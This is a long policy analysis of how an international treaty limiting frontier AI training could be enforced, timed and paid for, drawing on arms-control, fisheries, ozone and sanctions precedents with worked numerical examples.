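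As of 2016, no country had ever paid a fine under the EU's excessive deficit procedure, according to *Excessive deficit procedure without fines?* (auf dem Brinke, 2016). A doctoral thesis by Sacher examines four cases between 2013 and 2018 in which the European Commission could have proposed sanctions but did not. The cases involved Belgium, France, Spain and Portugal together, and Italy. The reform of the procedure had made it harder for governments to block a fine but had left the Commission free not to propose one. To be automatic, an obligation in an AI treaty would need to start when the test result arrived, without an official having to recommend it.

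The sanctions on Iran came back automatically, but the Council had to agree by consensus on who would sit on the panel of experts that reports violations, and for a year it couldn't (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). In September 2026 Russia and China, which maintain that the snapback never validly happened, vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. The sanctions remain in effect, but an American diplomat warned that the Council has lost its main source of impartial reporting on violations (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The parties to an AI treaty could reduce this danger by appointing and funding the inspectors when they sign.

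A default cannot bind a party that is free to rewrite it. Congress made spending cuts automatic in 1985, but it could undo them with another law whenever they became too painful. A treaty is harder to rewrite because both sides must agree, although a withdrawal clause may let one of them leave.

### Deposits forfeited on breach

A deposit secures the penalty in advance. If the optimist in the worked example hands over 110 units when it signs, and loses them if it reneges, it will comply even if the cost has risen to 300. It can accept the deposit requirement because it expects to get the money back.

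However, the deposit has to earn interest. At 3% a year, an optimist that received no interest on 110 units for five years would lose about 17.5 units, far more than its expected gain of 2 units from the treaty. Investors in the pandemic bonds paid in advance because they earned interest and a generous premium. Under the EU's rules in 2003, by contrast, a government had to make a deposit only after it had repeatedly failed to correct its deficit, and the deposit earned no interest. The Council would normally turn the deposit into a fine if the deficit continued for another two years. The government therefore had good reason to resist paying by the time the deposit was due.

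A fixed deposit may also be too small. If the cost of complying rises to 500 units, the optimist who doubted that powerful AI was coming will give up 110 units to avoid a net loss of 300. The parties could let the deposit grow with the AI industry's revenue, which would roughly follow the cost of a pause.

If a forfeited deposit goes to the pessimist, the pessimist has a reason to allege breaches that didn't happen, and the optimist will be reluctant to sign. Sending the money to a neutral fund, perhaps for safety research, removes that incentive. The parties would still need to keep the deposit where the government that paid it could not take it back.

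### Reciprocal suspension

Under reciprocal suspension, each party may stop performing its side of the agreement if the other stops. This is the easiest remedy for an optimist to accept, because it requires nothing of the optimist at signing and ensures that it won't have to hold back if its rival doesn't.

The threat to stop may not be credible, though. Suppose the trigger has fired, complying costs each party 150 units, and one party complying alone could still remove a quarter of the risk. The optimist now puts the risk at 4%, so it would gain 200 − 150 = 50 units if both complied. It would gain 100 units if it reneged while the pessimist kept complying, and nothing if both stopped, so a credible threat to stop would make it comply. But the pessimist puts the risk at 16%, so complying alone is worth 400 − 150 = 250 units to it. The optimist can work out that the pessimist won't stop, so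 it reneges.

The pessimist therefore needs to be able to withhold something that the optimist wants and the pessimist can do without. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for an international research effort that would pool talent and resources to attract signatories. Cutting the optimist off from that effort's laboratories would be a more credible punishment than ending the pessimist's own precautions. Snapback works similarly, since the European governments withdrew Iran's sanctions relief without giving up any protection of their own.

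Suspension can also destroy the monitoring that both sides need. Resolution 2231 records Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its own commitments. When sanctions returned in 2025, Iran said it would suspend a new arrangement to resume cooperation with the IAEA (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Inspectors had already been unable to verify Iran's stockpile since Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites that June. An AI treaty could exempt inspections from suspension, so that during a dispute over one obligation both sides could still verify the others.

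Each side may also describe its own breach as a response to the other's. Russia, China and Iran argued that the European governments could not invoke snapback because they had broken their own commitments first, and China blamed the American withdrawal in 2018 for the whole crisis. Naming a body in advance to decide who breached first would help, provided the parties accepted its decision.

### Technical limits on chips

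The most direct way to stop a party from breaking an agreement is to make breaking it physically difficult. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares two kinds of agreement that rely on features built into AI chips. In a verification-only agreement, the chips help each party check what the others are doing, but the parties have to respond to any breach themselves. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the rules, for example by blocking their own use in training runs above a certain size.

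A conditional treaty could leave such a limit switched off until the trigger fired. An optimist who doubts the trigger will fire would expect to use its chips normally and know that its rival faced the same limit. It would still worry about who could switch the limit on. If the optimist's consent were necessary, the limit would be no stronger than a promise, but if the pessimist could act alone, the optimist would be giving a rival control over its industry. The two parties and an outside body could each hold a digital key, with any two keys enough to activate the limit. If the parties disagreed about whether to pause, the outside body would then decide.

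Enforcement by chips puts the honest party at a serious disadvantage if the other party secretly finds a way round it. The honest party has to work out how to remove the limits from its own chips before it can respond, and the cheat uses that time to build a lead. Under a verification-only agreement, the honest party could respond sooner because its chips were never restricted.

The comparison changes if a short breach could do catastrophic damage or give the cheat a decisive advantage. Chips that prevented the breach would then be safer than chips that only reported it, because the report might come too late. But if the chips reported violations almost immediately, the cheat might have only hours to act. The parties' disagreement about risk can then become a disagreement about which chips to use, since a pessimist who thinks a few hours could be enough will insist on enforcement, while an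 optimist who finds that far-fetched will prefer verification.

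## Time limits and scheduled reviews

An if-then obligation leaves an optimist free until evidence of danger appears. A time-limited constraint applies from the first day, but the optimist knows when it could end and expects to have been proved right by then.

A *sunset clause* ends an obligation on a set date unless the parties renew it. A *review clause* requires the parties to reconsider the obligation at set times, but it stays the same unless they agree to change it. A *withdrawal clause* lets one party leave without the others' consent, usually after giving notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, has had versions of all three. Its initial term was 25 years, after which a conference would decide how long to extend it, and its members meet every five years to review it. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) quote its withdrawal clause, which requires three months'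 notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have put the departing state's supreme interests at risk.

A sunset clause frees every party on the same day, but a withdrawal clause can free one party while the others are still bound. That makes withdrawal the most useful exit for a state that wants to get ahead in a race, and the most alarming one for partners who fear losing it.

### What a time limit saves the optimist

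Suppose the constraint from the worked example costs each party 10 units a year for ten years, or 100 in all. The parties hold a review after the second year, and the constraint ends if the review clears the risk. An optimist who is 98% sure that it will expects to lose 20 units in the first two years, plus a 2% chance of losing another 80:

20 + 0.02 × 80 = 21.6 units.

The review cuts the optimist's expected cost by almost four-fifths, but the optimist still refuses because the constraint is worth only 5 units to it. The shortfall drops from 95 units to 16.6, which a pessimist could cover much more easily with a side payment.

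More confidence wouldn't close the gap, because even an optimist who was certain of the result would lose 20 units before the review. An optimist who is 98% sure would sign if the review came earlier, within about 16 weeks, but few reviews could settle anything about AI that quickly.

A time limit without a review is less useful. If the danger is the same in each of the ten years and the constraint ends after two, the optimist loses 20 units and gains 1, while the pessimist's net gain falls from 400 units to 80. Shortening the treaty reduces its costs and benefits in the same proportion, so a party that would lose from ten years of it would also lose from two. A good review, by contrast, ends the constraint only if there turns out to be no danger, so the pessimist gives up no protection.

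If the review finds danger instead, the optimist may want to keep the constraint. Its estimate of the risk would rise to 4%, as it did when the trigger fired in the if-then treaty. The optimist would then expect to gain 200 units from the remaining eight years of the constraint and lose 80.

All this assumes that the review reaches a clear result. An optimist who doubts that powerful AI is coming may point out after two years that it hasn't come, and the pessimist will answer that it may come in the third year. An optimist who trusts AI expects tests to show that it is safe, but the results may fall in Karnofsky's grey zone.

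### Who has to persuade whom

If the parties can't agree at a review, the *default rule* determines what happens to an obligation. When the rule is that an obligation lapses unless both parties renew it, the pessimist has to persuade the optimist that the danger is real. The optimist has to convince the pessimist that the danger has passed if the obligation continues until both agree to end it.

Suppose both parties think the review has a 50% chance of being inconclusive. The optimist thinks it has a 2% chance of finding danger, and the pessimist thinks it has a 30% chance. Each thinks that half the danger after the second year lies in cases where the review is inconclusive.

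| If the review is inconclusive | Optimist's cost and benefit | Optimist's net result | Pessimist's cost and benefit | Pessimist's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The constraint lapses | 21.6 and 3 | −18.6 | 44 and 300 | +256 |
| The constraint continues | 61.6 and 5 | −56.6 | 84 and 500 | +416 |

Continuation is worth 160 units more than lapse to the pessimist and 38 units less to the optimist. The pessimist could therefore compensate the optimist for accepting continuation as the default and still be better off. Otherwise the optimist will insist on lapse, and the pessimist may have made concessions for a treaty that ends after two years, just as the evidence becomes informative.

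Either default also gives one party a reason to hold out. If the constraint lapses by default, an optimist can demand concessions for renewing it, even if the optimist has privately come to want it. If the constraint continues by default, a pessimist can reject every test result as not good enough. The number of votes needed to override the default matters too, because letting one party end a treaty is very different from requiring three-quarters of the members to agree.

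An agreement's default can also fall between expiry and indefinite duration. Bunn (1994), who had helped negotiate the NPT, suggested extending it for successive 25-year periods, with each renewal automatic unless the members voted to stop. States without nuclear weapons would keep some leverage over the nuclear powers, but nobody would have to win a vote to keep the treaty in force. The agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean uses a similar rule with shorter periods.

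### Why states limit the length of treaties

Time limits are common in international law. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that the typical one has a finite duration. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a 2016 book, Koremenos reports that over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones have time limits.

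*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) explains time limits as a kind of insurance. Events outside states' control can change what each state gains from an agreement, and some states won't sign if bad luck could permanently lock them into a poor bargain. The theory predicts that states will limit an agreement's duration more often when the future is more uncertain and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when a time limit is burdensome to use.

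To test this, one group of coders judged what problems each agreement had to solve, while a separate group recorded its clauses. The first group counted uncertainty as high if a shock could substantially change who gained, or if it was very unclear how the agreement would work in practice. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) reports that 60% of the agreements, which date from 1925 to 2004, met this standard. The data strongly supported the prediction about uncertainty. An earlier version of the sample, with 145 agreements, shows a similar pattern by subject. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009) reports high uncertainty in 80% of economic agreements but only 48% of environmental ones. These figures are close to the shares of each type that were later found to have time limits.

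In 1962, for example, coffee-exporting countries agreed on quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. They could agree because the quotas would last only a few years. The countries kept cooperating under later agreements that changed the shares, and Brazil's fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983.

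Short-term treaties also seem easier to conclude. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a time limit took twice as long to negotiate. Negotiators may choose time limits for easier subjects, so the limit probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The sample also excludes failed negotiations, so it can't show how often a time limit would have prevented failure. *Design in Context* (2014) adds that the theory leaves out earlier agreements between the same states, even though the success of one agreement may shape the terms of the next.

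Koremenos's theory fits AI only partly. The states it describes are unsure how they will fare, and a time limit protects them if things go badly. The optimist in the worked example accepts a time limit because it is confident that it is right, and it may be hard to convince at the review if it turns out to be wrong.

Reviews are also useful only if the parties learn something in the meantime. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) develops a model in which renegotiation is less valuable when chance events make it hard to tell how an agreement is working. This could be a serious problem for AI. If two years pass under a constraint without a catastrophe, the pessimist can credit the constraint and the optimist can say there was never any danger, since both would have expected a quiet two years.

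### Four treaties that reached a deadline

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of the battle fleets and individual warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the treaty relevant to AI because it set numerical limits on technology that did not yet exist. It was to last until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone, then or later, by giving two years' notice.

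Japan had accepted three-fifths of the battleship tonnage that Britain and the United States could each have, and many of its naval officers resented this. It gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty as early as possible. The known end date had given Japan time to prepare, and its navy had already begun to plan the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty allowed.

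Time limits were also a concession to reluctant states in the negotiations over the NPT. In *Networked Nonproliferation*, Onderco describes how the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, while several of America's European allies objected. West Germany feared its industry would fall behind in modern technology. The Italian delegate compared a permanent commitment to an "iron corset" for future generations. Italy proposed a treaty that would renew itself automatically but let any state leave at the end of each period. The superpowers rejected this easy exit and instead offered a 25-year term, after which a majority would decide on an extension.

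The bargain worked well for those who wanted a permanent treaty. By 1995 the European allies had dropped their objections. Jayantha Dhanapala presided over that year's conference, which had to decide how long to extend the treaty, not whether to extend it (Dhanapala and Rydell 2005, *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*). The main resistance to a permanent treaty now came from developing countries that thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm and feared losing leverage over them. The Acronym Institute reports that South Africa had explored a rolling 25-year extension but found little support and came under American pressure to back an indefinite one.

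Canada's proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely eventually had 111 sponsors among the 178 members, according to a conference record from the United Nations (1995). The members adopted it without a vote, together with a promise of stronger reviews. The time limit had given the European sceptics 25 years of experience with the treaty before this decision, but that can be only part of the reason they were persuaded, because the United States had also given its allies military support and security guarantees.

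The reviews have had less effect since then. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document. Disputes over Iran and the Russian occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant were among the reasons. The treaty's obligations continue regardless, which reassures anyone who fears the spread of nuclear weapons but frustrates states that accepted the reviews in place of leverage.

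The whaling moratorium shows how a promised review can disappoint the side that expected to benefit from it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. It also promised to assess whale stocks by 1990 and then consider other limits. Its scientists developed a cautious method for calculating safe catches, which the commission accepted in 1994 but has never used to allow commercial whaling.

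Any change to the ban needs a three-quarters majority, and many members had come to oppose whaling on principle, so evidence about whale numbers could not change their minds. Norway, which had formally objected and so was not bound, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019. If the ban had needed a three-quarters majority to continue past 1990, its opponents could have ended it with just over a quarter of the votes.

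New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had the opposite default. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it by up to five. They extended it for the full five years in 2021, a few days before it would have ended. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without anyone having to denounce it or win a vote. The suspension suggests that the treaty was already in serious trouble, so a different default might have preserved little more than its text.

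An earlier deadline had also caused trouble. New START's predecessor expired in December 2009 before its replacement was ready, so for more than a year the two countries could not inspect each other's nuclear forces.

| Agreement | What happened without a new decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | It continued, but one party could end it for all | Japan ended it on the earliest possible date |
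| NPT, 1995 | A majority had to choose the length of the extension | Indefinite extension |
| Whaling moratorium | The ban continued unless three-quarters voted to change it | Still in force, but Norway and Japan hunt outside it |
| New START | It lapsed, and the parties could extend it by only five years | Expired in 2026 |

In both the whaling and New START cases, the default prevailed because the two sides couldn't agree on anything else. Parties to an AI treaty should therefore choose a default they could accept, and not rely on a future review to change it.

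### Finke's proposal for an AI treaty

In a paper presented at a workshop in July 2026, Lennart Finke examines how a treaty that limits the computation used to train AI models should end. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specified a test for whether its purpose had been achieved. Their clauses on ending mostly deal with states that want to leave before that point. An AI treaty needs such a test because its supporters generally want AI development to resume once it is safe.

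Finke uses the term *relaxation condition* for a condition that loosens the treaty's limit once met. It is like a trigger in reverse, because the restriction is already in force and evidence of safety loosens it. He grades seven options on how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and how well similar clauses have worked before.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
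|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a later decision will specify | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

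Finke ranks accuracy as the most important quality, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Progress in preparedness does best on that ranking, but nobody yet knows how to define it. A council of experts could judge whether the risk had fallen far enough, but governments might not accept its judgement. A narrower test could check whether skilled attackers can still get harmful answers out of a model. Finke describes one system that attackers tested for about 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test questions. When its developers opened it to the public, several people found such a method within five days.

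Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation drafted conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. Member states would have to approve these conditions. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events led it to do so. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer also left its details for later, but unlike Finke's treaty, it imposed no binding limits in the meantime.

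In the worked example, an optimist would still refuse, because over five years it would lose 50 units and, if the danger is the same each year, gain protection worth 2.5 units to it. Finke doesn't try to win over such a party. He assumes that the states that sign will regard AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s, although he expects some to be more worried than others.

Those differences could cause trouble after five years. An extension requires agreement, so the treaty seems to lapse without it. A less worried state could reject every proposed condition and wait, leaving its partners to choose between weak conditions and no treaty. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of states might be enough, but the parties would then argue about which states belonged to it. The treaty could instead set a default that gives neither side all it wants. For example, the limit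 could double every year until the parties agreed on conditions. A state that wanted no limit would then have to wait, and one that wanted a permanent limit would have a reason to negotiate.

A fixed end date also lets developers prepare. Finke warns that companies that expect the treaty to end could spend its last years getting ready to expand, much as Japan did before 1936. Several developers would then start very large training runs at the same time, just after the treaty expired, which could be more dangerous than if there had been no treaty.

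Finke keeps the notice period short in case a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to catch up and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a large one so far took about four months, so that much notice would let a member leave in time to stay ahead. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build advanced AI. But a departing state would probably judge for itself whether events were extraordinary. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and other states still dispute whether it validly left. A pessimist might reasonably regard Finke's treaty as binding members for only four months at a time.

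### Whether reviews can keep up with AI

During the NPT negotiations, Switzerland argued that nuclear science was developing too quickly and unpredictably for a permanent commitment. The Washington Naval Treaty required a conference after eight years to consider changes in technology. Eight years would be far too long to wait before reviewing an AI agreement, even if that interval suited battleships.

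Even over five years, a fixed limit would become 3⁵ = 243 times looser at the lowest estimate of efficiency gains given earlier, threefold a year. The pessimist would lose much of its protection without anyone voting to relax the treaty. A treaty that also slowed research into better training methods would preserve more of that protection, so the right interval depends partly on how well it slows that research.

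Very frequent reviews also have drawbacks. Bunn feared that a two-year extension of the NPT would encourage states to plan for nuclear weapons in case the treaty ended. AI developers could likewise react to a short treaty by ordering chips and preparing training runs. Evidence also takes time to gather. If laboratory trials took place every six months, as METR has proposed, the parties would have at most two new results to consider at an annual review. They would also barely have finished one negotiation before the next began.

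The parties could put different decisions on different schedules. A technical body might adjust the computation limit every few months within a range set by the treaty, while governments reconsidered the treaty itself every two years. The optimist would want a cap on how fast the limit could be tightened, and the pessimist would want a cap on how fast it could be loosened. If they agreed on both caps when they signed, they would not have to renegotiate for routine changes.

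Reviews could also depend on AI progress instead of the date. In an earlier example, effective compute grew ninefold a year. At that rate, a review after every ninefold increase would take place once a year, or every six months if progress doubled in speed. But if progress stalled, no review would take place, and an optimist who had correctly predicted the stall would remain bound by an unnecessary constraint. The optimist should therefore insist on a review after a ninefold increase or after two years, whichever comes first.

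## Paying sceptics to accept constraints

A review after two years cuts the optimist's expected loss from 95 units to 16.6, but the optimist still has no reason to sign an agreement it expects to lose from. The pessimist can offer a side payment to cover the remaining 16.6 units.

### The range of payments that suits both sides

Under the *participation condition*, a party signs willingly only if it expects, by its own beliefs, to do better with the agreement than without it. In the worked example, the optimist expects to lose 95 units from the unconditional constraint and the pessimist expects to gain 400, so the condition fails for the optimist. If the pessimist pays the optimist an amount *t*, the optimist's expected gain becomes *t* − 95 and the pessimist's becomes 400 − *t*. Both are positive for any payment between 95 and 400. With a payment of 200 units, for example, the optimist expects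 to gain 105 and the pessimist 200.

The range depends on what the pessimist is buying. The table applies the same calculation to designs from earlier sections.

| Agreement | Least the optimist will accept | Most the pessimist will pay | Pessimist's gain at the lowest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional constraint | 95 | 400 | 305 |
| Constraint with a conclusive review after two years | 16.6 | At least 400 | At least 383.4 |
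| Constraint after a capability test, with an optimist who trusts AI | 86 | 350 | 264 |
| Constraint after an incident, with an optimist who trusts AI | 0 | 180 | 180 |

The optimist who trusts AI would sign the incident-based treaty without being paid. But a pessimist with money to spend should not settle for that treaty, because the pessimist would be 84 units better off paying for the capability trigger and 125 units better off paying for the unconditional constraint.

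These figures assume that neither party would adopt the constraint without an agreement. Suppose the pessimist could remove a quarter of the risk by adopting it alone. That is worth 250 units to the pessimist and costs 100, so it would adopt the constraint even without an agreement and gain 150. It would then pay at most another 250 to bring the optimist in. The optimist would ask for 97.5 units, slightly more than before, because it would get 2.5 units of protection for free by staying out. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), a paper on space debris, applies a rule for this situation. Each member first receives what it could get by leaving while the others stayed, and the members then share whatever is left. If they shared it equally here, the payment would be about 174 units.

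Economists have mostly studied side payments between parties with different interests. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), for instance, models countries that suffer from pollution and countries that don't. Everyone in that model can agree that the unharmed countries deserve compensation for cutting their emissions. A pessimist about AI, however, thinks the optimist is in as much danger as everyone else and would gain 400 units from the constraint without any payment. The pessimist's government would have to explain to voters why it was paying a rival to accept something it believed was good for the rival.

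### Paying only if no catastrophe happens

The pessimist could promise to pay the optimist later, but only if no catastrophe has occurred by then. If both parties adopt the constraint, the pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, so it expects a promise of 100 units to cost 0.95 × 100 = 95 units. The optimist puts the chance at 0.05%, so it values the promise at 0.9995 × 100 = 99.95 units.

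Deferring the payment helps only slightly, because even the pessimist expects to survive and pay. The optimist would accept a promise of just over 95 units, which would cost the pessimist about 90.3 in expectation. That saves less than 5 units compared with paying at once. Like the sceptics who bet against the end of the world, the optimist would also have to trust the other side to pay years later. If it put the chance of default above about 5%, it would value a promise of 100 units at less than 95 in cash.

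The pessimist could save more by tying the payment to an event they disagree about more sharply. The optimist who doubts that powerful AI is coming gives the capability trigger a 2% chance of firing, while the pessimist gives it 50%. A promise of 100 units, due only if the trigger hasn't fired, has an expected value of 98 units to the optimist and an expected cost of 50 to the pessimist. But most of this saving comes from a bet on the trigger. The pessimist would also save 100 units if it got someone to declare that the trigger had fired. An optimist who trusts AI would value the promise at only 10 units, because it expects the trigger to fire.

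### What to pay with

Some payments would speed up the activity that the treaty is meant to slow down.

| Payment | Who might receive it | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Money | States | Small, unless the state spends it on AI |
| Advanced chips | States | Direct increase in speed |
| Access to another country's models | States | Increase if the models can do AI research |
| A share of profits from AI | States | Reason to want faster growth, unless only approved systems count |
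| Inspection at the pessimist's expense | States | None |
| Public contracts | Companies | Increase if the contract calls for more capable models |
| Computing power | Companies | Direct increase, unless the company may use it only for safety research |
| Protection from lawsuits | Companies | Possible increase, because releasing a risky model costs less |

Chips are the clearest case of a payment that adds to the risk. Suppose the constraint lowers the pessimist's estimate of the risk from 10% to 5%, but a payment in chips raises it to 6%. The pessimist loses 100 units from the extra percentage point, in addition to the price of the chips. If the chips raised the risk to 9%, they would eliminate the pessimist's entire gain.

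Even so, the United States and China now often bargain over chips. In the months before a May 2026 summit in Beijing, the United States eased controls on some AI chips, and China suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. In return for easing its controls, the United States mainly got a supply of minerals rather than a limit on AI. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, warns that this approach may sacrifice a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. The Steady State and Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, object that a country can't claim to be winning the AI race while it gives a competitor the tools to catch up.

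A payment is also wasted if the recipient doesn't want it. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that in the December 2025 chip sales, Washington got little in return for chips that China didn't even want. A safety treaty could offer chips with the built-in limits described earlier, which would let the recipient serve customers but not do very large training runs. China would probably value those chips even less.

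Giving the optimist access to models is safer if it can use them for medicine or education but not for building better AI. That restriction would be hard to enforce if the optimist held the weights, so the pessimist would have to run the models itself and let the optimist use them remotely. The optimist might then worry that the pessimist could cut off its access.

The parties could share profits through a joint laboratory. In some of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, only an international laboratory may develop models above a certain size, such as 10²³ or 10²⁴ operations. Members could share the income from its models, so an optimist would recover part of what it gave up. The amount would depend on how useful the models were, and an optimist might expect its own companies to do better.

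Paying for inspection is the safest option, but it can't replace the other payments. It saves the optimist only the cost of inspection, which is far less than the 95 units the optimist loses under the constraint.

Public contracts are probably the most practical way to pay companies. A government could buy only from developers that accept the constraint, and ask for reliable versions of existing models instead of more capable ones. Protection from lawsuits needs no public money, but it moves the cost of accidents to the victims. It also gives companies less reason to be careful, so the government would need to make the protection depend on strict safety requirements.

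### Sealskins for Canada and Japan

One of the oldest treaties to pay for restraint concerned fur seals in the North Pacific. The seals bred on islands belonging to the United States, Russia and Japan, but hunters from other countries could shoot them at sea. Hunting at sea was especially destructive because, as NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* explains, shooting a female in effect killed three seals: the mother, her nursing pup and the one she was carrying.

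Legal rulings did not stop the hunting. *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration* recounts that a tribunal in the 1890s rejected American claims to control the seals at sea and set its own rules to protect them, but sealing at sea then increased. A convention of 1897 needed the support of Great Britain, which then handled Canada's foreign affairs. Britain disapproved, and the convention never took effect, according to the notes to the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*.

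In 1911 the four powers agreed to ban sealing at sea, and the countries with breeding islands paid for the ban in sealskins. *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* (1911) sets out the terms:

- The United States and Russia each gave 15% of the skins from their islands to Canada and another 15% to Japan. Japan gave 10% of its own, smaller harvest to each of the other three.
- The United States paid Great Britain and Japan $200,000 each at the start, as an advance on their skins.
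- If the United States stopped all commercial killing to let the herd recover, it paid each of them $10,000 a year. It could take this back later in skins, with 4% interest.
- If the American herd fell below 100,000 seals, the United States could suspend killing without paying anything.
- No party could import skins from these herds unless the country that owned the breeding grounds had certified them.

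The treaty was to last fifteen years, after which any party could end it with a year's notice. It remained in force for about thirty years, until October 1941. In 1912 Congress banned sealing for five years, and NOAA credits the ban with allowing the herd to recover.

Canada and Japan received a share of the catch, so they gained when there were more seals. The United States could recover most of its early payments from the larger harvests that followed. A share of the profits from approved AI systems might give an optimist a similar interest in a treaty's success.

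However, the parties to the seal treaty didn't disagree much about the danger. Anyone could count the animals on the beaches, and by 1911 the herds were close to collapse. The sealing nations mainly wanted compensation for giving up the hunt. A party that is optimistic about AI believes it can have the profits without the restraint, so an offered share of those profits is worth less to it than a share of the skins was to Canada.

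### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries needed refrigerators and air conditioning, and they had done little to cause the problem, so many saw no reason to pay more for substitutes. Richer countries agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra costs of switching. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

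Because the fund pays for particular things, such as new factory equipment, the recipient can't easily spend the money on making more of the banned chemicals. The AI equivalent would be paying for security, testing and inspection instead of handing over cash or chips.

The fund now also supports the Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of greenhouse gases used in cooling. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that the fund has approved plans in 91 countries at a cost of $174.5 million. World production and consumption of these gases peaked in 2023. Better technology may explain part of the fall, but few environmental treaties achieve such a high rate of compliance.

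The arrangement's weakness is that the parties decide every three years how much money to provide. In 2023 they agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest sum ever, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. For 2027 to 2029, an expert panel estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion would be needed (allAfrica's *Rwanda*, 2026). In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million (EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares*, 2026), which is 41% to 57% of the estimate.

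An optimist that accepts a ten-year constraint in return for payments that come up for renewal every three years risks remaining bound after the payments stop. To protect itself, it could ask the pessimist to put the whole sum in escrow at the start, or insist that the constraint loosen whenever the payments fall short.

### Ecuador's oil

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil, a fifth of the country's reserves, under the Yasuní National Park if the rest of the world paid Ecuador $3.6 billion over thirteen years, half of what the country expected to earn from the oil. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador* (2013) describes the terms. The United Nations Development Programme would manage the money, and Ecuador would spend it on renewable energy, forests and social programmes. Anyone who gave at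 least $50,000 would receive a certificate entitling them to a refund, without interest, if Ecuador drilled.

Ecuador said it needed $100 million by the end of 2011 to continue, and announced pledges of $116 million. But about $47 million of that was German technical assistance that bypassed the fund. By August 2013 donors had committed $52.2 million to the fund but deposited only $10.2 million, about 0.3% of what Ecuador wanted. Italy had promised $44 million and deposited less than $4 million. Correa ended the scheme that month and said the world had failed Ecuador.

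Donors had several reasons to hold back. Michigan Public (2013) said that, viewed in a certain way, the offer could sound "a bit like blackmail". Gudrun Kopp, a senior official in Germany's development ministry, told a parliamentary commission in 2011 that a direct payment could set a very costly precedent. Martin and Scholz (2014), in *Toward a revolutionary path*, point to Correa's public pursuit of a "Plan B" to drill. Ecuador also encouraged oil investment on the edge of the protected field and arranged to sell oil to China in advance. The Broker's *Why did the Yasuni ITT initiative fail* says these moves confused the public at home and abroad.

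Ecuador had to show donors that it would drill for oil unless they paid, because otherwise they had no reason to pay. But each step towards drilling made donors doubt that it would stop if they paid. An AI developer that asked for money to pause a training run would have the same problem, because it would have to keep preparing the run to show that the payment was needed.

Ecuador later found it hard to give up the oil even without a deal. In 2023, 58.95% of voters chose to stop drilling in the field (Morales, *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero*, 2024). The government closed the first of 247 wells a year later. Oil was still flowing in September 2026, according to Amazon Watch's *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026).

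### Pretended optimism

If pessimists pay optimists to sign, a pessimist has a reason to pretend to be an optimist. Paying the bluffer wastes money, because they would eventually sign for nothing, but refusing to pay a sincere optimist means there is no treaty.

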